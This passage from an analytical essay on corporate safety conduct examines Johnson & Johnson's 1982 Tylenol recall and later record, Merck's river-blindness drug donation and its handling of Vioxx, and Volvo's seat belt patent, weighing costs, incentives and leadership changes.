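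The pledge predicted Monsanto's later conduct on the same hazard reasonably well. Environmental spending fell after Monsanto finished "racing" to install equipment for the deadline, but the equipment stayed in place, and the company's American air emissions fell by another 2.1 million pounds in 1993.

Monsanto's record on other hazards is harder to judge. Its environmental penalties rose from $3,000 in 1987 to $545,500 in 1988, peaked in 1990 and 1991, and then dropped. The rise came just after its pledge, but Monsanto noted that penalties usually follow an alleged violation by two to five years. Most of the penalties in the peak years therefore probably concerned conduct from before the pledge or soon after it. Some concerned much older conduct, because Monsanto, like DuPont, had joined EPA's audit programme and paid penalties for failing to submit chemical studies in earlier years.

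## The 1982 Tylenol recall and Johnson & Johnson's later record

In October 1982, Johnson & Johnson (J&J), an American health care company, recalled about 31 million bottles of Tylenol capsules after someone put cyanide in a few of them and killed seven people in the Chicago area. Business schools have taught the recall as a model of ethical conduct ever since. J&J could take back its product without admitting fault because it was responding to a stranger's crime, whereas DuPont, 3M and Monsanto were dealing with dangers in chemicals they had made themselves.

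### From the first warning to the national recall

Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) recounts that Mary Kellerman, who was 12, woke with a sore throat on 29 September and took a Tylenol. By the evening of 1 October, investigators had confirmed seven deaths, including hers. J&J learned of the poisonings from a Chicago reporter, according to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), an inside account published in Fortune that November. A Chicago Tribune reconstruction from forty years later, republished by Windy City Word, reports that executives at McNeil, the J&J subsidiary that made Tylenol, asked the deputy medical examiner whether he had to name the brand. He asked if they had a better idea, and they admitted they did not.

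J&J's first recall came that afternoon and covered a single production lot, according to The Caucus Blog (2019). The national recall followed five days later:

| 1982 | Events and official action | J&J's action |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 30 September | Medical examiner's office names Tylenol; police clear shops in the suburb of Arlington Heights | Recalls one lot, about 93,000 bottles |
| Friday 1 October | Investigators link a death to a second lot | Extends the recall to that lot, about 171,000 bottles |
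| Saturday 2 October | Chicago bans all sales of Tylenol | Opposes the ban as too broad |
| Monday 4 October | FBI and FDA advise against a national recall, by the J&J chairman's account | Proposes recalling Extra-Strength capsules |
| Tuesday 5 October | Report of strychnine in Tylenol capsules in California | Recalls all capsules, about 31 million bottles |

The first two recalls covered less than 1 percent of the bottles J&J eventually took back. Meanwhile, others were removing Tylenol from sale. Some pharmacies pulled every Tylenol product and others only the Extra-Strength capsules, according to Drug Topics' *Amid tampering crisis, magazine urges caution*. J&J was willing to have those capsules removed, but it objected that Chicago's ban would also deprive hospitals of Tylenol with codeine, a widely prescribed painkiller. The Illinois attorney general, Ty Fahner, told residents not to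 use any Tylenol they had at home. He also asked James Burke, J&J's chairman, to take the product off the shelves, and Burke agreed after a few days.

Accounts conflict on FDA's role. Burke told Moore that he wanted a recall and that the agency feared it would cause more anxiety than it relieved. Windy City Word reports that FDA pushed for a national recall in the first days. Burke's version is closer to the events, but it flatters him. The agency may have changed its mind, or different officials may have given different advice. FDA had no power to order the recall, so the recall was legally voluntary.

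The recall may not have saved many lives. Laboratories checked more than 10 million capsules and found three more poisoned bottles. A customer had returned one to a supermarket on Chicago's North Side, and another came from a shop in the suburb of Wheaton. At least two were therefore from the area where officials had already warned people. But J&J could not have known this on 5 October. Two days earlier, tests on thousands of capsules from five western and southwestern states had found no cyanide, according to the radio report in Past Daily's *October 3, 1982*. One of those states was California, where the strychnine case then occurred.

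### What the recall cost

J&J estimated the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax, most of it for buying bottles back and shipping them for disposal. The bottles also had a retail value of just over $100 million, so the two figures are easy to confuse. At the 46 percent federal tax rate of the time, the cost after tax would have been about $54 million. J&J had about $5.4 billion in annual sales and could afford this, though its third-quarter earnings fell to 51 cents a share from 78 cents a year earlier.

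Analysts expected fourth-quarter sales of non-prescription Tylenol, normally more than $100 million, to fall by 70 percent. Adding those lost sales to the cost of the recall gives a total of at least $170 million. This total overstates what the recall cost, because lost sales are not all lost profit and frightened customers would have stopped buying Tylenol even without a recall.

Tylenol held 35 percent of the painkiller market before the poisonings according to Moore, and 37 percent according to Windy City Word, which reports that Tylenol's share fell to about 7 percent and recovered to 30 percent by the autumn of 1983. The drop is consistent with Moore's report that sales initially fell by 80 percent. The recall caused part of the drop by removing 35 to 40 percent of the Tylenol line from shops. If those figures refer to sales, and no customers had changed brands or switched to tablets,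 the recall alone would have cut Tylenol's share from 37 to about 27 percent, since the whole market would also have shrunk. Fear probably explains most of the remaining decline.

To estimate the net cost, we have to ask what J&J would have earned by leaving the capsules on sale. It would not have earned much from the capsules themselves, since 61 percent of the Tylenol users it surveyed said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules in future. The rest of the brand was worth far more. Half of those surveyed were also wary of the tablets, and Tylenol had supplied 7 percent of J&J's sales but 15 to 20 percent of its profits. (Fortune (2024) puts it at 17 percent of 1981 net income.)

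If Tylenol earned 20 cents after tax on each dollar of sales, the recall would have paid for itself by preventing the loss of $270 million in sales. That was 18 percent of three years' sales at the $500 million a year J&J had expected for 1983. If shops would have returned half the bottles for a refund anyway, saving 9 percent would have been enough. J&J could easily have lost more than that if it had left the capsules on sale after seven deaths, and an eighth death might have destroyed the brand.

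The expected net cost was therefore probably small, and may have been negative. Some outsiders thought the money was wasted. Jerry Della Femina, a prominent advertising executive, predicted that the Tylenol name would disappear within a year. J&J's managers disagreed, and one told Moore that Tylenol would still lead the market in their worst case, in which it kept only half its customers. When Burke relaunched the capsules, he called restoring the brand a "moral imperative as well as good business."

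The recall should have raised an observer's opinion of J&J only a little, because a company that cared only about profit would also have had good reason to order it. It also put J&J's reputation at less risk than most recalls do. Recalling a defective product usually reveals that the company made one, but 87 percent of Tylenol users in J&J's survey already understood that the maker was not responsible for the deaths.

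J&J's openness about cyanide is somewhat better evidence of good faith. McNeil managers first said there was none at the plant. When executives learned that a laboratory next door used cyanide to test raw materials, they told the press the next morning, while people still wondered whether the poison had come from the factory. Inspectors would probably have found the cyanide soon anyway. A toxicologist who visited on 5 October learned that McNeil kept it in three unlocked laboratories, to which more than 1,000 people had access.

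The admiring accounts leave things out. *NYT Foster Obit Repeats Tylenol PR Myths* (2013), from the public relations trade publication O'Dwyer's, complains that J&J never openly took questions about alternatives such as selling the drug only as tablets. The victims' families argued in court that J&J should have foreseen tampering. The company had received nearly 300 complaints about tampering, mix-ups or contamination before the killings, and it already sold Tylenol to hospitals in tamper-evident packaging. For a product that sold in tens of millions of bottles, 300 complaints of several kinds were a weak warning. The hospital packaging is more awkward for the company, because it shows J&J already had a precaution it did not offer in shops. J&J settled in 1991 without admitting wrongdoing.

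### Tampering after 1982

J&J announced Tylenol's return on 11 November 1982, less than six weeks after the national recall. The new package had glued flaps, a plastic band around the cap and a foil seal over the bottle's mouth. McNeil's chairman, David Collins, later said the company had been considering such measures for years. By then the seals were only partly voluntary. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had already passed an ordinance requiring seals, and the federal government planned to push for tamper-resistant packaging on all non-prescription drugs, according to the news digest *Tuesday October 5, 1982* (1982).

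The company also resumed selling capsules that anyone could pull apart and refill. The families' lawyers practised this and could usually do it in about 30 seconds. Tablets were harder to poison but less profitable. An Extra-Strength capsule sold for about 5½ cents, a penny more than a tablet, and J&J thought some customers found capsules more effective because they looked like prescription drugs.

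In February 1986, Diane Elsroth, a 23-year-old stenographer, died in Yonkers, New York, after taking a cyanide-filled Tylenol capsule from a newly opened bottle. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyanide Found in 2nd Tylenol Bottle; Warning Issued* reported that investigators soon found a second poisoned bottle, from a different factory, with all three seals intact. Police later found that they could remove and replace the seals undetectably with a soldering iron. California told shops to stop selling the capsules, and J&J then gave up pull-apart capsules altogether. "I wish we had never gone back to marketing these capsules," Burke said.

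J&J's conduct on tampering after the recall was good but incomplete. It quickly improved the packaging, which helped sell the product, but kept the more profitable format until another customer died. The seals made tampering harder, though we cannot know how many poisonings they prevented.

### McNeil's hidden recall and its factory

McNeil handled a much smaller problem differently in 2008 and 2009. After finding that some of its ibuprofen painkiller, Motrin, might not dissolve properly, it hired contractors to buy the affected packets from shops instead of announcing a recall. In 2010, a committee of the House of Representatives released documents showing that the contractors had been told to act like ordinary customers and not to mention a recall. J&J and the FDA disagreed about how much the agency had known. William Weldon, then J&J's chief executive, told the committee that McNeil should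 have handled the matter differently.

The defect was minor compared with cyanide, and the purchases removed Motrin from shops, but customers who had already bought it got no warning. A public recall in 1982 improved J&J's reputation because the public knew about the danger and the company was not to blame for it. An announcement in 2009 would have harmed that reputation by revealing a fault of McNeil's that the public did not know about.

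Larger recalls followed. McNeil recalled 21 Tylenol products in September 2009 over possible bacterial contamination, and about 50 products in January 2010 after customers complained of mouldy smells and nausea. On 30 April 2010 it recalled 43 children's medicines, more than 136 million bottles by the House committee's count. O'Rourke (2010) reports in *Tylenol's Headache* that FDA inspectors had found 20 violations at the factory in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, including bacteria in raw materials, repairs made with duct tape and holes in the ceiling. McNeil had also received 46 complaints about dark specks in its medicines since June 2009 without investigating the cause.

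This recall involved more than four times as many bottles as the one in 1982, but the FDA thought serious harm was unlikely, and no injuries were known when O'Rourke wrote. McNeil stopped production at the plant and apologized. In March 2015 it pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanour for distributing adulterated medicine, after metal particles got into children's liquid products, and agreed to pay $25 million.

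The Fort Washington factory had made some of the capsules recalled in 1982. By 2009, manufacturing there was not as careful as the recall might have suggested. However, the recall was a response to tampering by an outsider, which did not test McNeil's quality control.

### Hip implants and Risperdal

Two other J&J subsidiaries faced serious cases at about the same time. In August 2010 DePuy, which makes artificial joints, recalled a metal hip implant that about 93,000 patients had received. British records showed that roughly one in eight of the implants needed replacing within five years. In November 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 American patients who had already had the implant removed.

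That same month, J&J and its subsidiaries agreed to pay more than $2.2 billion to settle criminal and civil cases over their marketing of Risperdal, an antipsychotic, and two other drugs. The Justice Department accused the subsidiary Janssen of promoting Risperdal for elderly people with dementia, a use the FDA had not approved. Janssen pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over this marketing. J&J denied the government's civil allegations.

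The two cases totaled about $4.7 billion, or 47 times the pre-tax cost of the Tylenol recall. That ratio is a poor measure of how J&J's character had changed, because the cases involved different harms and legal rules, and J&J was a much larger company by then. The DePuy case is especially weak evidence of a decline, since J&J bought DePuy only in 1998.

### The talc lawsuits

J&J's longest dispute concerns its baby powder, which it made for decades from talc, a mineral that can occur alongside asbestos. Plaintiffs allege that asbestos in the powder caused ovarian cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. Johnson & Johnson (2026) maintains that its talc is safe, contains no asbestos and does not cause cancer. It stopped selling the talc version in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, and calls the worldwide withdrawal a commercial decision.

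Beginning in 2021, J&J placed its talc liabilities in new subsidiaries and tried three times to settle the claims in bankruptcy court. Courts dismissed all three cases, according to The Nation's *J&J proposes US$5.5bn settlement for ovarian talc claims* (2026). Juries have reached very different conclusions. In October 2025, a California jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family, according to Roeder, Muller and Langreth's *Johnson & Johnson to pay $5.5 billion to settle talc-related cancer claims*. In June 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that J&J had not been negligent in a case over three women's deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Johnson & Johnson beats lawsuit alleging that talc caused 3 women's cancer* (2026).

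On 22 July 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered plaintiffs in about 69,000 lawsuits to show why the court should not dismiss their cases. She doubted that they had admissible evidence of specific causation, meaning evidence that talc caused a particular woman's cancer, not just that it can cause ovarian cancer. Five days later J&J announced a proposed settlement of $5.5 billion for about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, on condition that at least 95 percent of claimants take part. A lawyer who negotiated for the plaintiffs told The Nation that the total could reach $7 billion or more.

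The proposed settlement is weak evidence that J&J's talc caused cancer, because a company that expected to win most trials might still pay the average of about $72,000 a claim to avoid another verdict like the one in California. The July order is also weak evidence that the powder was harmless, since a substance can raise the risk of cancer across a population even if no one can prove which cases it caused.

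The settlement does not cover future claims or mesothelioma, although J&J says it has settled about 95 percent of the mesothelioma lawsuits filed. J&J won a mesothelioma trial in Ohio in October 2026 (Field, 2026, *J&J Wins Ohio Talc Mesothelioma Trial*). Two weeks later, a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million to another talc user (Salvatore, 2026, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*). In November, a federal judge narrowed a separate class action by women who fear they will develop ovarian cancer, leaving claims from seven states and the District of Columbia (Capriel, 2026, *NJ Judge Limits J&J Talc Class Action To 7 States, DC*).

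### Whether a good company declined

People often explain the contrast between J&J's recall and its later cases by saying that the company was admirable under Burke and deteriorated after he left. Burke ran J&J from 1976 to 1989, so he was in charge for both the 1982 recall and the end of capsules in 1986. The secret purchases of Motrin happened about 20 years after he retired, under his second successor. In the earlier example, where each year brought a 10 percent chance of new managers, an observer's belief that the company was careful would have fallen from 63 percent in 1982 to about 32 percent by 2009, barely above the initial 30 percent. By then, the Tylenol recall was a poor basis for predicting McNeil's conduct.

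The talc dispute is harder to fit into a story of decline because it began before the recall. Moore writes that J&J executives in 1982 were still bitter about a 1973 report, which he calls misleading, that some baby powder contained asbestos. In 2018 Reuters concluded from internal documents that some tests from the early 1970s onward had found small amounts of asbestos in J&J's talc. It also reported that J&J assured the FDA in 1976 that its samples were free of asbestos, without disclosing at least three tests from 1972 to 1975 that had found it. J&J called the investigation false and said thousands of tests had shown its powder was free of asbestos.

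If Reuters was right, J&J was withholding evidence about one product several years before it won praise for its openness about another. DuPont was similarly withholding evidence about a different product when it gave up CFCs. A change of leaders could not explain the contrast at J&J, because Burke became chief executive in the year of the assurance to FDA and was still in charge in 1982, though his position alone does not show that he knew about the tests. The talc evidence would not count against the view that J&J's conduct later declined if the company's account was right. Because the amounts were small and the test methods are still in dispute, the evidence weakens that view but does not disprove it.

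In 1982, Burke took over the crisis from McNeil and said it was hard to convince its managers that J&J "didn't care what it cost to fix the problem." He thought the decisions would have been much harder if Tylenol had been a separate company. The recall is therefore better evidence about Burke and his headquarters than about McNeil, and it is little evidence about Janssen, which had no part in it.

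J&J's size makes its record look worse than a smaller company's would. In 1982 it already owned 149 companies besides McNeil. If each of 150 subsidiaries had a 1 percent chance of a serious violation in any year, J&J would have at least one violation in 78 percent of years, while an independent company with the same standards would have one about once a century. The number of J&J's scandals is therefore not enough to conclude that it was less careful than other drug companies. Size is a much weaker excuse for the Motrin purchases, because McNeil knew about the defect and chose to keep the recall secret.

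## Merck's free river-blindness drug and its handling of Vioxx

On 21 October 1987 Merck, an American drug company, promised to give away its new treatment for river blindness to everyone who needed it. Like the Tylenol recall, the decision became a standard case in business ethics courses. In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller with sales of about $2.5 billion a year, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Only the withdrawal was a costly voluntary safety action, because the gift did not address a danger created by Merck's products.

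### How Merck came to give the drug away

River blindness comes from a parasitic worm that black flies spread when they bite. The adult worms live under the skin and release millions of microscopic offspring, which cause terrible itching and, if they reach the eyes, blindness. In 1978 the Merck parasitologist William Campbell noticed that ivermectin, which the company was developing for livestock, killed a related worm in horses. He wanted Roy Vagelos, then head of research, to pay for human trials, although hardly any patients could afford the drug.

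Weiss and Bollier's teaching case, *Merck & Company, Inc*, sets out what Vagelos had to weigh. If the drug harmed people, the news could damage sales of the animal version, and free tablets might end up on the black market. But refusing could demoralize researchers who saw their work as relieving human suffering. The trials would also be relatively cheap, since Merck had already done much of the development for animals. Vagelos agreed to the trials. In *The Moral Corporation*, written with Louis Galambos, he recalls being so new to business that he still considered himself a physician first.

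By 1987 trials with the World Health Organization had shown that the drug was safe and effective, and Merck looked for someone to pay for it. *The Mectizan (Ivermectin) Donation Program for Riverblindness*, a World Bank paper by Coyne and Berk, reports that the company first proposed charging $3 and later $1, but no government or international organization would pay. Vagelos told Penn Today that patients could not have afforded even five cents a tablet. He also suggested to Donald Regan, President Reagan's chief of staff, that the United States buy the drug at cost and distribute it as a goodwill gesture. Regan liked the idea, but an aide then told Vagelos that there was no money.

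Merck therefore decided to donate the drug only after failing to sell it. Coyne and Berk explain that donating also had disadvantages. Unexpected side effects might appear, Merck would have to make the tablets for many years, and people might expect the next tropical medicine to be free too, which would discourage research. Abandoning the drug would have left millions of people untreated and hurt Merck's image, since many people by then knew the treatment existed. Merck reportedly did not work out the full cost or consider tax relief before deciding. If so, its managers did not calculate very closely, though they would have known without a formal estimate that the tablets were cheap to make.

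### What the donation cost

Merck gave up almost no sales by donating the drug, because the human version had no paying customers. Merck was already selling an animal version, with annual sales of $250 million to $300 million according to In Vivo's *MERCK's MECTIZAN (IVERMECTIN) THIRD WORLD GIVEAWAY*. An independent committee was responsible for keeping the free tablets away from farmers, and Coyne and Berk knew of no effect on Merck's veterinary market.

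The size of the gift depends on how one values a tablet. Merck puts the value at $1.50, according to *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs*. The stated value of its donations from 2005 to 2011 was $3.8 billion, but by one estimate the tablets cost Merck about $600 million, or roughly 24 cents each. The journalist Apoorva Mandavilli notes that companies that donate drugs can also deduct up to twice the product's cost from their taxable income. At the 35 percent federal tax rate of the time, the full deduction would save 70 cents per dollar of cost, leaving Merck with a net cost of about $180 million over seven years, or $26 million a year. That was about 0.1 percent of the $22.9 billion in 2004 sales reported in Merck's *Committed to Making a Difference*.

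Merck also gained admirers, and Vagelos thought that the effect on morale and recruiting was "worth whatever the cost is." The donation may therefore have gained Merck more than it cost. But in 1987 Merck promised an unlimited quantity for an unlimited time, and it could not have known how little this would cost.

The donation is good evidence that Merck's managers wanted to help people when they could do so at little cost, but poor evidence of how they would treat a danger in a profitable product. A company that was careless about side effects could have given away the same tablets at the same expense, and it would have valued the resulting reputation at least as much as Merck did, because that reputation could protect it if trouble arose elsewhere.

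The programme included some safety work. Some people in Cameroon who carried another parasitic worm, Loa loa, had bad reactions to the drug. Investigators examined the cases on site, and expert panels advised on precautions. But a drug company has to monitor side effects even when it gives the product away, and because the tablets were free, these reports didn't put any revenue from them at risk.

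### Whether Merck kept the promise

Merck has kept its promise for almost four decades. It donated 170,000 treatments in 1988 and 385 million in 2023, according to the Mectizan Donation Program's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026). By the end of 2025 it had shipped 14.7 billion tablets, enough for 5.24 billion treatments. The programme exists to distribute Merck's donations, so it is not a neutral source, but health ministries in dozens of countries would notice if the tablets stopped arriving.

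The programme approved 349.1 million treatments in 2025, 14 percent fewer than the year before. Merck does not appear to have caused the fall. Angola and Mozambique suspended their applications because they lacked money for distribution, and Ghana, Tanzania and Togo cut back from two rounds of treatment to one. The programme also postponed decisions on Guinea and Nigeria until 2026. Part of the long-term decline in demand will come from countries eliminating transmission of river blindness, as Niger did in January 2025, the first African country to do so.

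Merck has also extended the donation, though more cautiously than in 1987. In 1998 it added lymphatic filariasis, another disease caused by parasitic worms, in countries that also have river blindness. For countries without river blindness, it offers up to 100 million treatments a year and has committed to this only until 2030. Of the treatments approved in 2025, about 51 million came under this capped offer and the other 298 million under the open-ended one.

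The 1987 promise was much easier to check than DuPont's pledge on CFCs. If a country with river blindness qualified for the drug and did not receive it, everyone involved would know that Merck had failed.

### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck designed Vioxx to avoid this. Merck tested whether it did in VIGOR, a trial that gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx. The patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

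When Bombardier and colleagues published the trial in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, they left out three of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors issued an expression of concern in December 2005, after a memorandum from the litigation showed that at least two of the authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after the cut-off date for counting such events. But the trial counted stomach problems for another month, so the drug's main benefit had longer to appear than its main risk. Merck had told the FDA about the three cases before the paper came out, so the omission misled doctors who relied on the journal more than the regulator.

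Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting patients' hearts, as aspirin does, and said Vioxx had done no harm. This was a reasonable hypothesis, because naproxen and aspirin can both make blood less likely to clot and nobody in VIGOR took a placebo. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks, and aspirin had prevented only 44 percent in a large trial of American doctors. If naproxen prevented 40 percent and Vioxx had no effect, a result at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for the published count of 17 to 4. Leaving out three heart attacks therefore made Merck's explanation look noticeably more plausible than it was.

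A trial designed to count heart attacks could have settled whether Vioxx caused them. Mattera's *Merck*, a corporate watchdog's profile that concentrates on the company's misdeeds, summarizes New York Times reporting that Merck cancelled plans for such a trial in 2002, contrary to what it had said. Meanwhile, the company promoted Vioxx heavily. In September 2001 the FDA sent it a warning letter for playing down the heart attacks in VIGOR, and in April 2002 the agency approved a label that described them but did not say that Vioxx had caused them.

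Researchers who later examined Merck's documents and trial data found that the company had other reasons for concern. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), who had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, studied two trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001, an internal Merck analysis counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those assigned to a placebo. The count Merck sent to the FDA that July showed a smaller difference because it left out many of the deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking the drug. These were deaths from all causes, so they do not prove that Vioxx damaged the heart. But naproxen could not explain the difference, since neither trial used it. Ross and colleagues (2009) pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and concluded that they pointed to a cardiovascular risk by June 2001.

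### The withdrawal of September 2004

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had started to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Its 2,586 patients took either the ordinary daily dose of Vioxx or a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, a difference of about seven events for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

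The Michigan Daily reported a lecture in which Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended the withdrawal of Vioxx. He said that he had told his staff to consider only patient safety, and that Merck had withdrawn the drug within a week of learning the results, even though some insiders wanted to inform the FDA and keep selling it. By the time he spoke, Merck's shares had lost 42 percent of their value.

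Gilmartin had some grounds for saying that Merck could have kept Vioxx on sale. As with Tylenol, the FDA could not order a recall, and in February 2005 its outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market. A company that cared only about profit might well have asked for a stronger warning and tried to keep part of its sales.

But that alternative would probably have earned Merck much less than $2.5 billion a year. About two million people were taking Vioxx in 2004. If a warning had halved both the number of patients and the revenue, the remaining million patients would have suffered about 7,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events each year, at the rate in APPROVe. If every victim had sued and Merck had settled for $180,000 each, roughly what it later paid per lawsuit, it would have paid almost $1.3 billion a year, slightly more than the remaining sales.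 Many victims would not have sued, and a clear warning would have helped Merck in court, so the real bill might have been far smaller. But managers could see the danger at the time, when estimates of Merck's legal liability already ran to $12 billion or more.

Whether Merck withdrew Vioxx promptly depends on which trial we count from. It acted within a week of the APPROVe results, but about four and a half years after it learned the VIGOR results. According to Mattera, the New York Times reported that nearly a year before the withdrawal, Merck had received preliminary results from another study that indicated a cardiovascular problem. In 2000, a careful company would have published all 20 heart attacks, warned doctors plainly, and started a trial to find out whether Vioxx was the cause. It need not have withdrawn the drug yet, since naproxen was still a possible explanation for the VIGOR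 results and some patients badly needed a painkiller that spared their stomachs.

The withdrawal should therefore raise an observer's opinion of Merck only modestly, and the company's conduct in the years before should lower that opinion by more. Unusually, the costly action and the worst conduct concerned the same hazard. Anyone who saw only the withdrawal would have thought Merck acted as soon as it knew enough to worry.

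### The harm and the settlements

Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in The Lancet that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They multiplied the number of people who took the drug by their normal risk of heart disease and by the increase in risk seen in trials. The estimate is therefore sensitive to small numbers of heart attacks in trials such as VIGOR, and it assumes that ordinary patients responded to the drug as trial participants did.

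An audience member at Gilmartin's lecture put the deaths from Vioxx at more than 100,000, and Gilmartin called the figure "absurd." Graham and colleagues cited a fatality rate of 44 percent for such cases, which would imply between 39,000 and 62,000 deaths. Gilmartin was probably right that the audience member's figure was too high, but even a third of the lower estimate would be about 13,000 deaths.

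Most of the legal claims ended in four settlements, which Mattera lists:

| Year | Claims over Vioxx | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 27,000 lawsuits | $4.85 billion |
| 2008 | States' claims that advertising played down the risks | $58 million |
| 2011 | Federal criminal and civil case | $950 million |
| 2016 | Shareholders' claims of misleading statements | $830 million |

The total of about $6.7 billion is less than three years of Vioxx sales. Before the 2007 settlement, Merck won some trials and lost others, including one in Texas in which the jury awarded $253 million. As part of the 2011 settlement, Merck pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $321.6 million. The plea was not an admission that Merck hid the risk to the heart. The civil part of the settlement covered allegations of false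 statements about that risk, but Merck did not admit them.

### Whether a new chief executive explains the difference

Vagelos, a doctor, ran Merck from 1985 to 1994, when the company began giving away Mectizan. Gilmartin, a professional manager, replaced him, and Merck sold Vioxx entirely under Gilmartin. The change in leadership might seem to explain why Merck gave away Mectizan but mishandled Vioxx. A columnist in Pharma Manufacturing's *Therapeutic Dose* wrote in 2005 that Vagelos had at least "kept the big picture in mind."

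Vagelos's account of his management offers some support. He told Pharmaceutical Executive that he had made it "a personal mission" to keep up with what Merck's sales representatives were telling doctors. If he had still been in charge, he might have stopped them from playing down VIGOR. But this is a retired executive's description of himself, and Gilmartin could also claim good intentions. The Michigan Daily reports that Gilmartin set up Merck's first ethics office within a year of taking over, along with a confidential telephone line for employees' ethical concerns.

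Several facts count against the explanation. Merck had not become less generous under Gilmartin. He continued the Mectizan donation, and in 1998, a year before Vioxx went on sale, the company extended it to a second disease. Merck reported that in 2004 the Chronicle of Philanthropy ranked it the largest corporate donor in the United States for the second year running. Gilmartin also withdrew Vioxx against the advice of some of his colleagues.

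Merck's research management, which made the first decisions about VIGOR, had hardly changed since the Mectizan donation. Edward Scolnick, the scientist with the most responsibility for interpreting VIGOR, took over the laboratories from Vagelos in 1985 and ran them until the end of 2002. He was already head of research when Merck announced the donation, and Gilmartin had not brought him in. In March 2000, after seeing the VIGOR results, Scolnick wrote in an email that the cardiovascular events were clearly there and came from the way the drug worked. Merck's lawyers said that critics had quoted such messages out of context, and Scolnick may have come to believe the naproxen explanation.

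Merck's earlier record also had flaws. According to Mattera, the company had not adequately tested Indocin, an arthritis drug it sold in the 1960s, for effectiveness and side effects. In 1969 the FDA ordered Merck to tone down its claims for an antibiotic. Both episodes came before Vagelos joined in 1975, so they are consistent with his having improved the company for a time, but they make it harder to blame Gilmartin for ending a long tradition of carefulness.

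The money at stake explains the contrast at least as well as the change of leader does. Merck could give away Mectizan without losing a customer, whereas a frank warning about Vioxx would have put billions of dollars in sales at risk. Vagelos himself said in *Millions for Viagra, Pennies for Diseases of the Poor*, an article in the American magazine The Nation, that a company with shareholders could not devote a laboratory to the diseases of poor countries "because it will go broke." We cannot judge from the donation whether he would have handled Vioxx better, because it doesn't show how he responded to similar evidence against one of Merck's best-selling drugs.

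## Volvo's seat belt patent and safety as a brand

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo began fitting a seat belt with one strap across the chest and another across the hips. The company is now famous for letting competitors use the patented design free of charge. Unlike Merck's river-blindness drug, the belt reduced a danger in the company's own product. Volvo also advertises its cars as safe, so it may earn a return on safety every year in a way that DuPont and Merck did not.

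### What the patent covered

Nils Bohlin had designed ejection seats for the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958 as its first safety engineer. The Swedish patent application for his belt dates from 29 August 1958, according to the German patent office's article *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* (DPMA). The American patent, number 3,043,625, was granted on 10 July 1962 and named Volvo as the owner, according to the fact-checking website Truth or Fiction. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so Volvo could have charged for the design in the United States until 1979. Iowa's transport department (Iowa DOT, 2024) is wrong to write that Volvo did not patent the belt.

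Bohlin improved the three-point belt but did not invent it. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, applied for a patent on a combined shoulder and lap belt in 1951, according to The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt*. Their buckle sat over the abdomen, where it could injure soft organs in a crash. The Swedish patent office was unsure that Bohlin's belt was new because an earlier three-point belt existed, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. Bohlin anchored the buckle to the car's structure, low beside the hip, so that the two straps formed a V, the lap strap stayed over the pelvis, and the wearer could fasten the belt with one hand. Volvo Cars (2009) itself calls this "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation."

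Volvo had also benefited from other people's research. In the mid-1950s the state power company Vattenfall, worried about crashes among its employees, asked carmakers for seat belts, but they replied that belts would frighten motorists. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then developed a diagonal belt, which Volvo fitted to some models in 1958. Vattenfall maintains that Volvo's 1959 belt was based on this work. *The seat belt* (Andréasson and Bäckström, 2000), which Vattenfall published, also counts the three-point construction as part of the company's research. In *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, Bohlin (1981) credited the two engineers with laying the foundation for later belts, but presented the three-point belt as Volvo's own answer to the faults of the diagonal one.

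### What "free" meant

Volvo Cars writes that it "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a short biography from a university programme on invention, dates the decision to around 1963. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says others could use the belt "without payment or claims."

These descriptions leave the legal terms unclear. Volvo may have granted a free licence to any company that asked, announced publicly that it would not sue, or just never sued. A competitor could have relied on either of the first two when designing its cars, but in the third case it would have risked a lawsuit until the patent expired.

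All three accounts appeared more than forty years after the belt did, and the earlier evidence is thinner. In *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, Bohlin (1977) wrote that many manufacturers had adopted some of the belt's features, "partly due to regulations". He did not mention a free patent there or in his 1981 paper. The 1981 omission is a little surprising because that paper is largely a history of how Volvo's design influenced competitors and regulators, although engineers have little reason to discuss licences at a technical conference.

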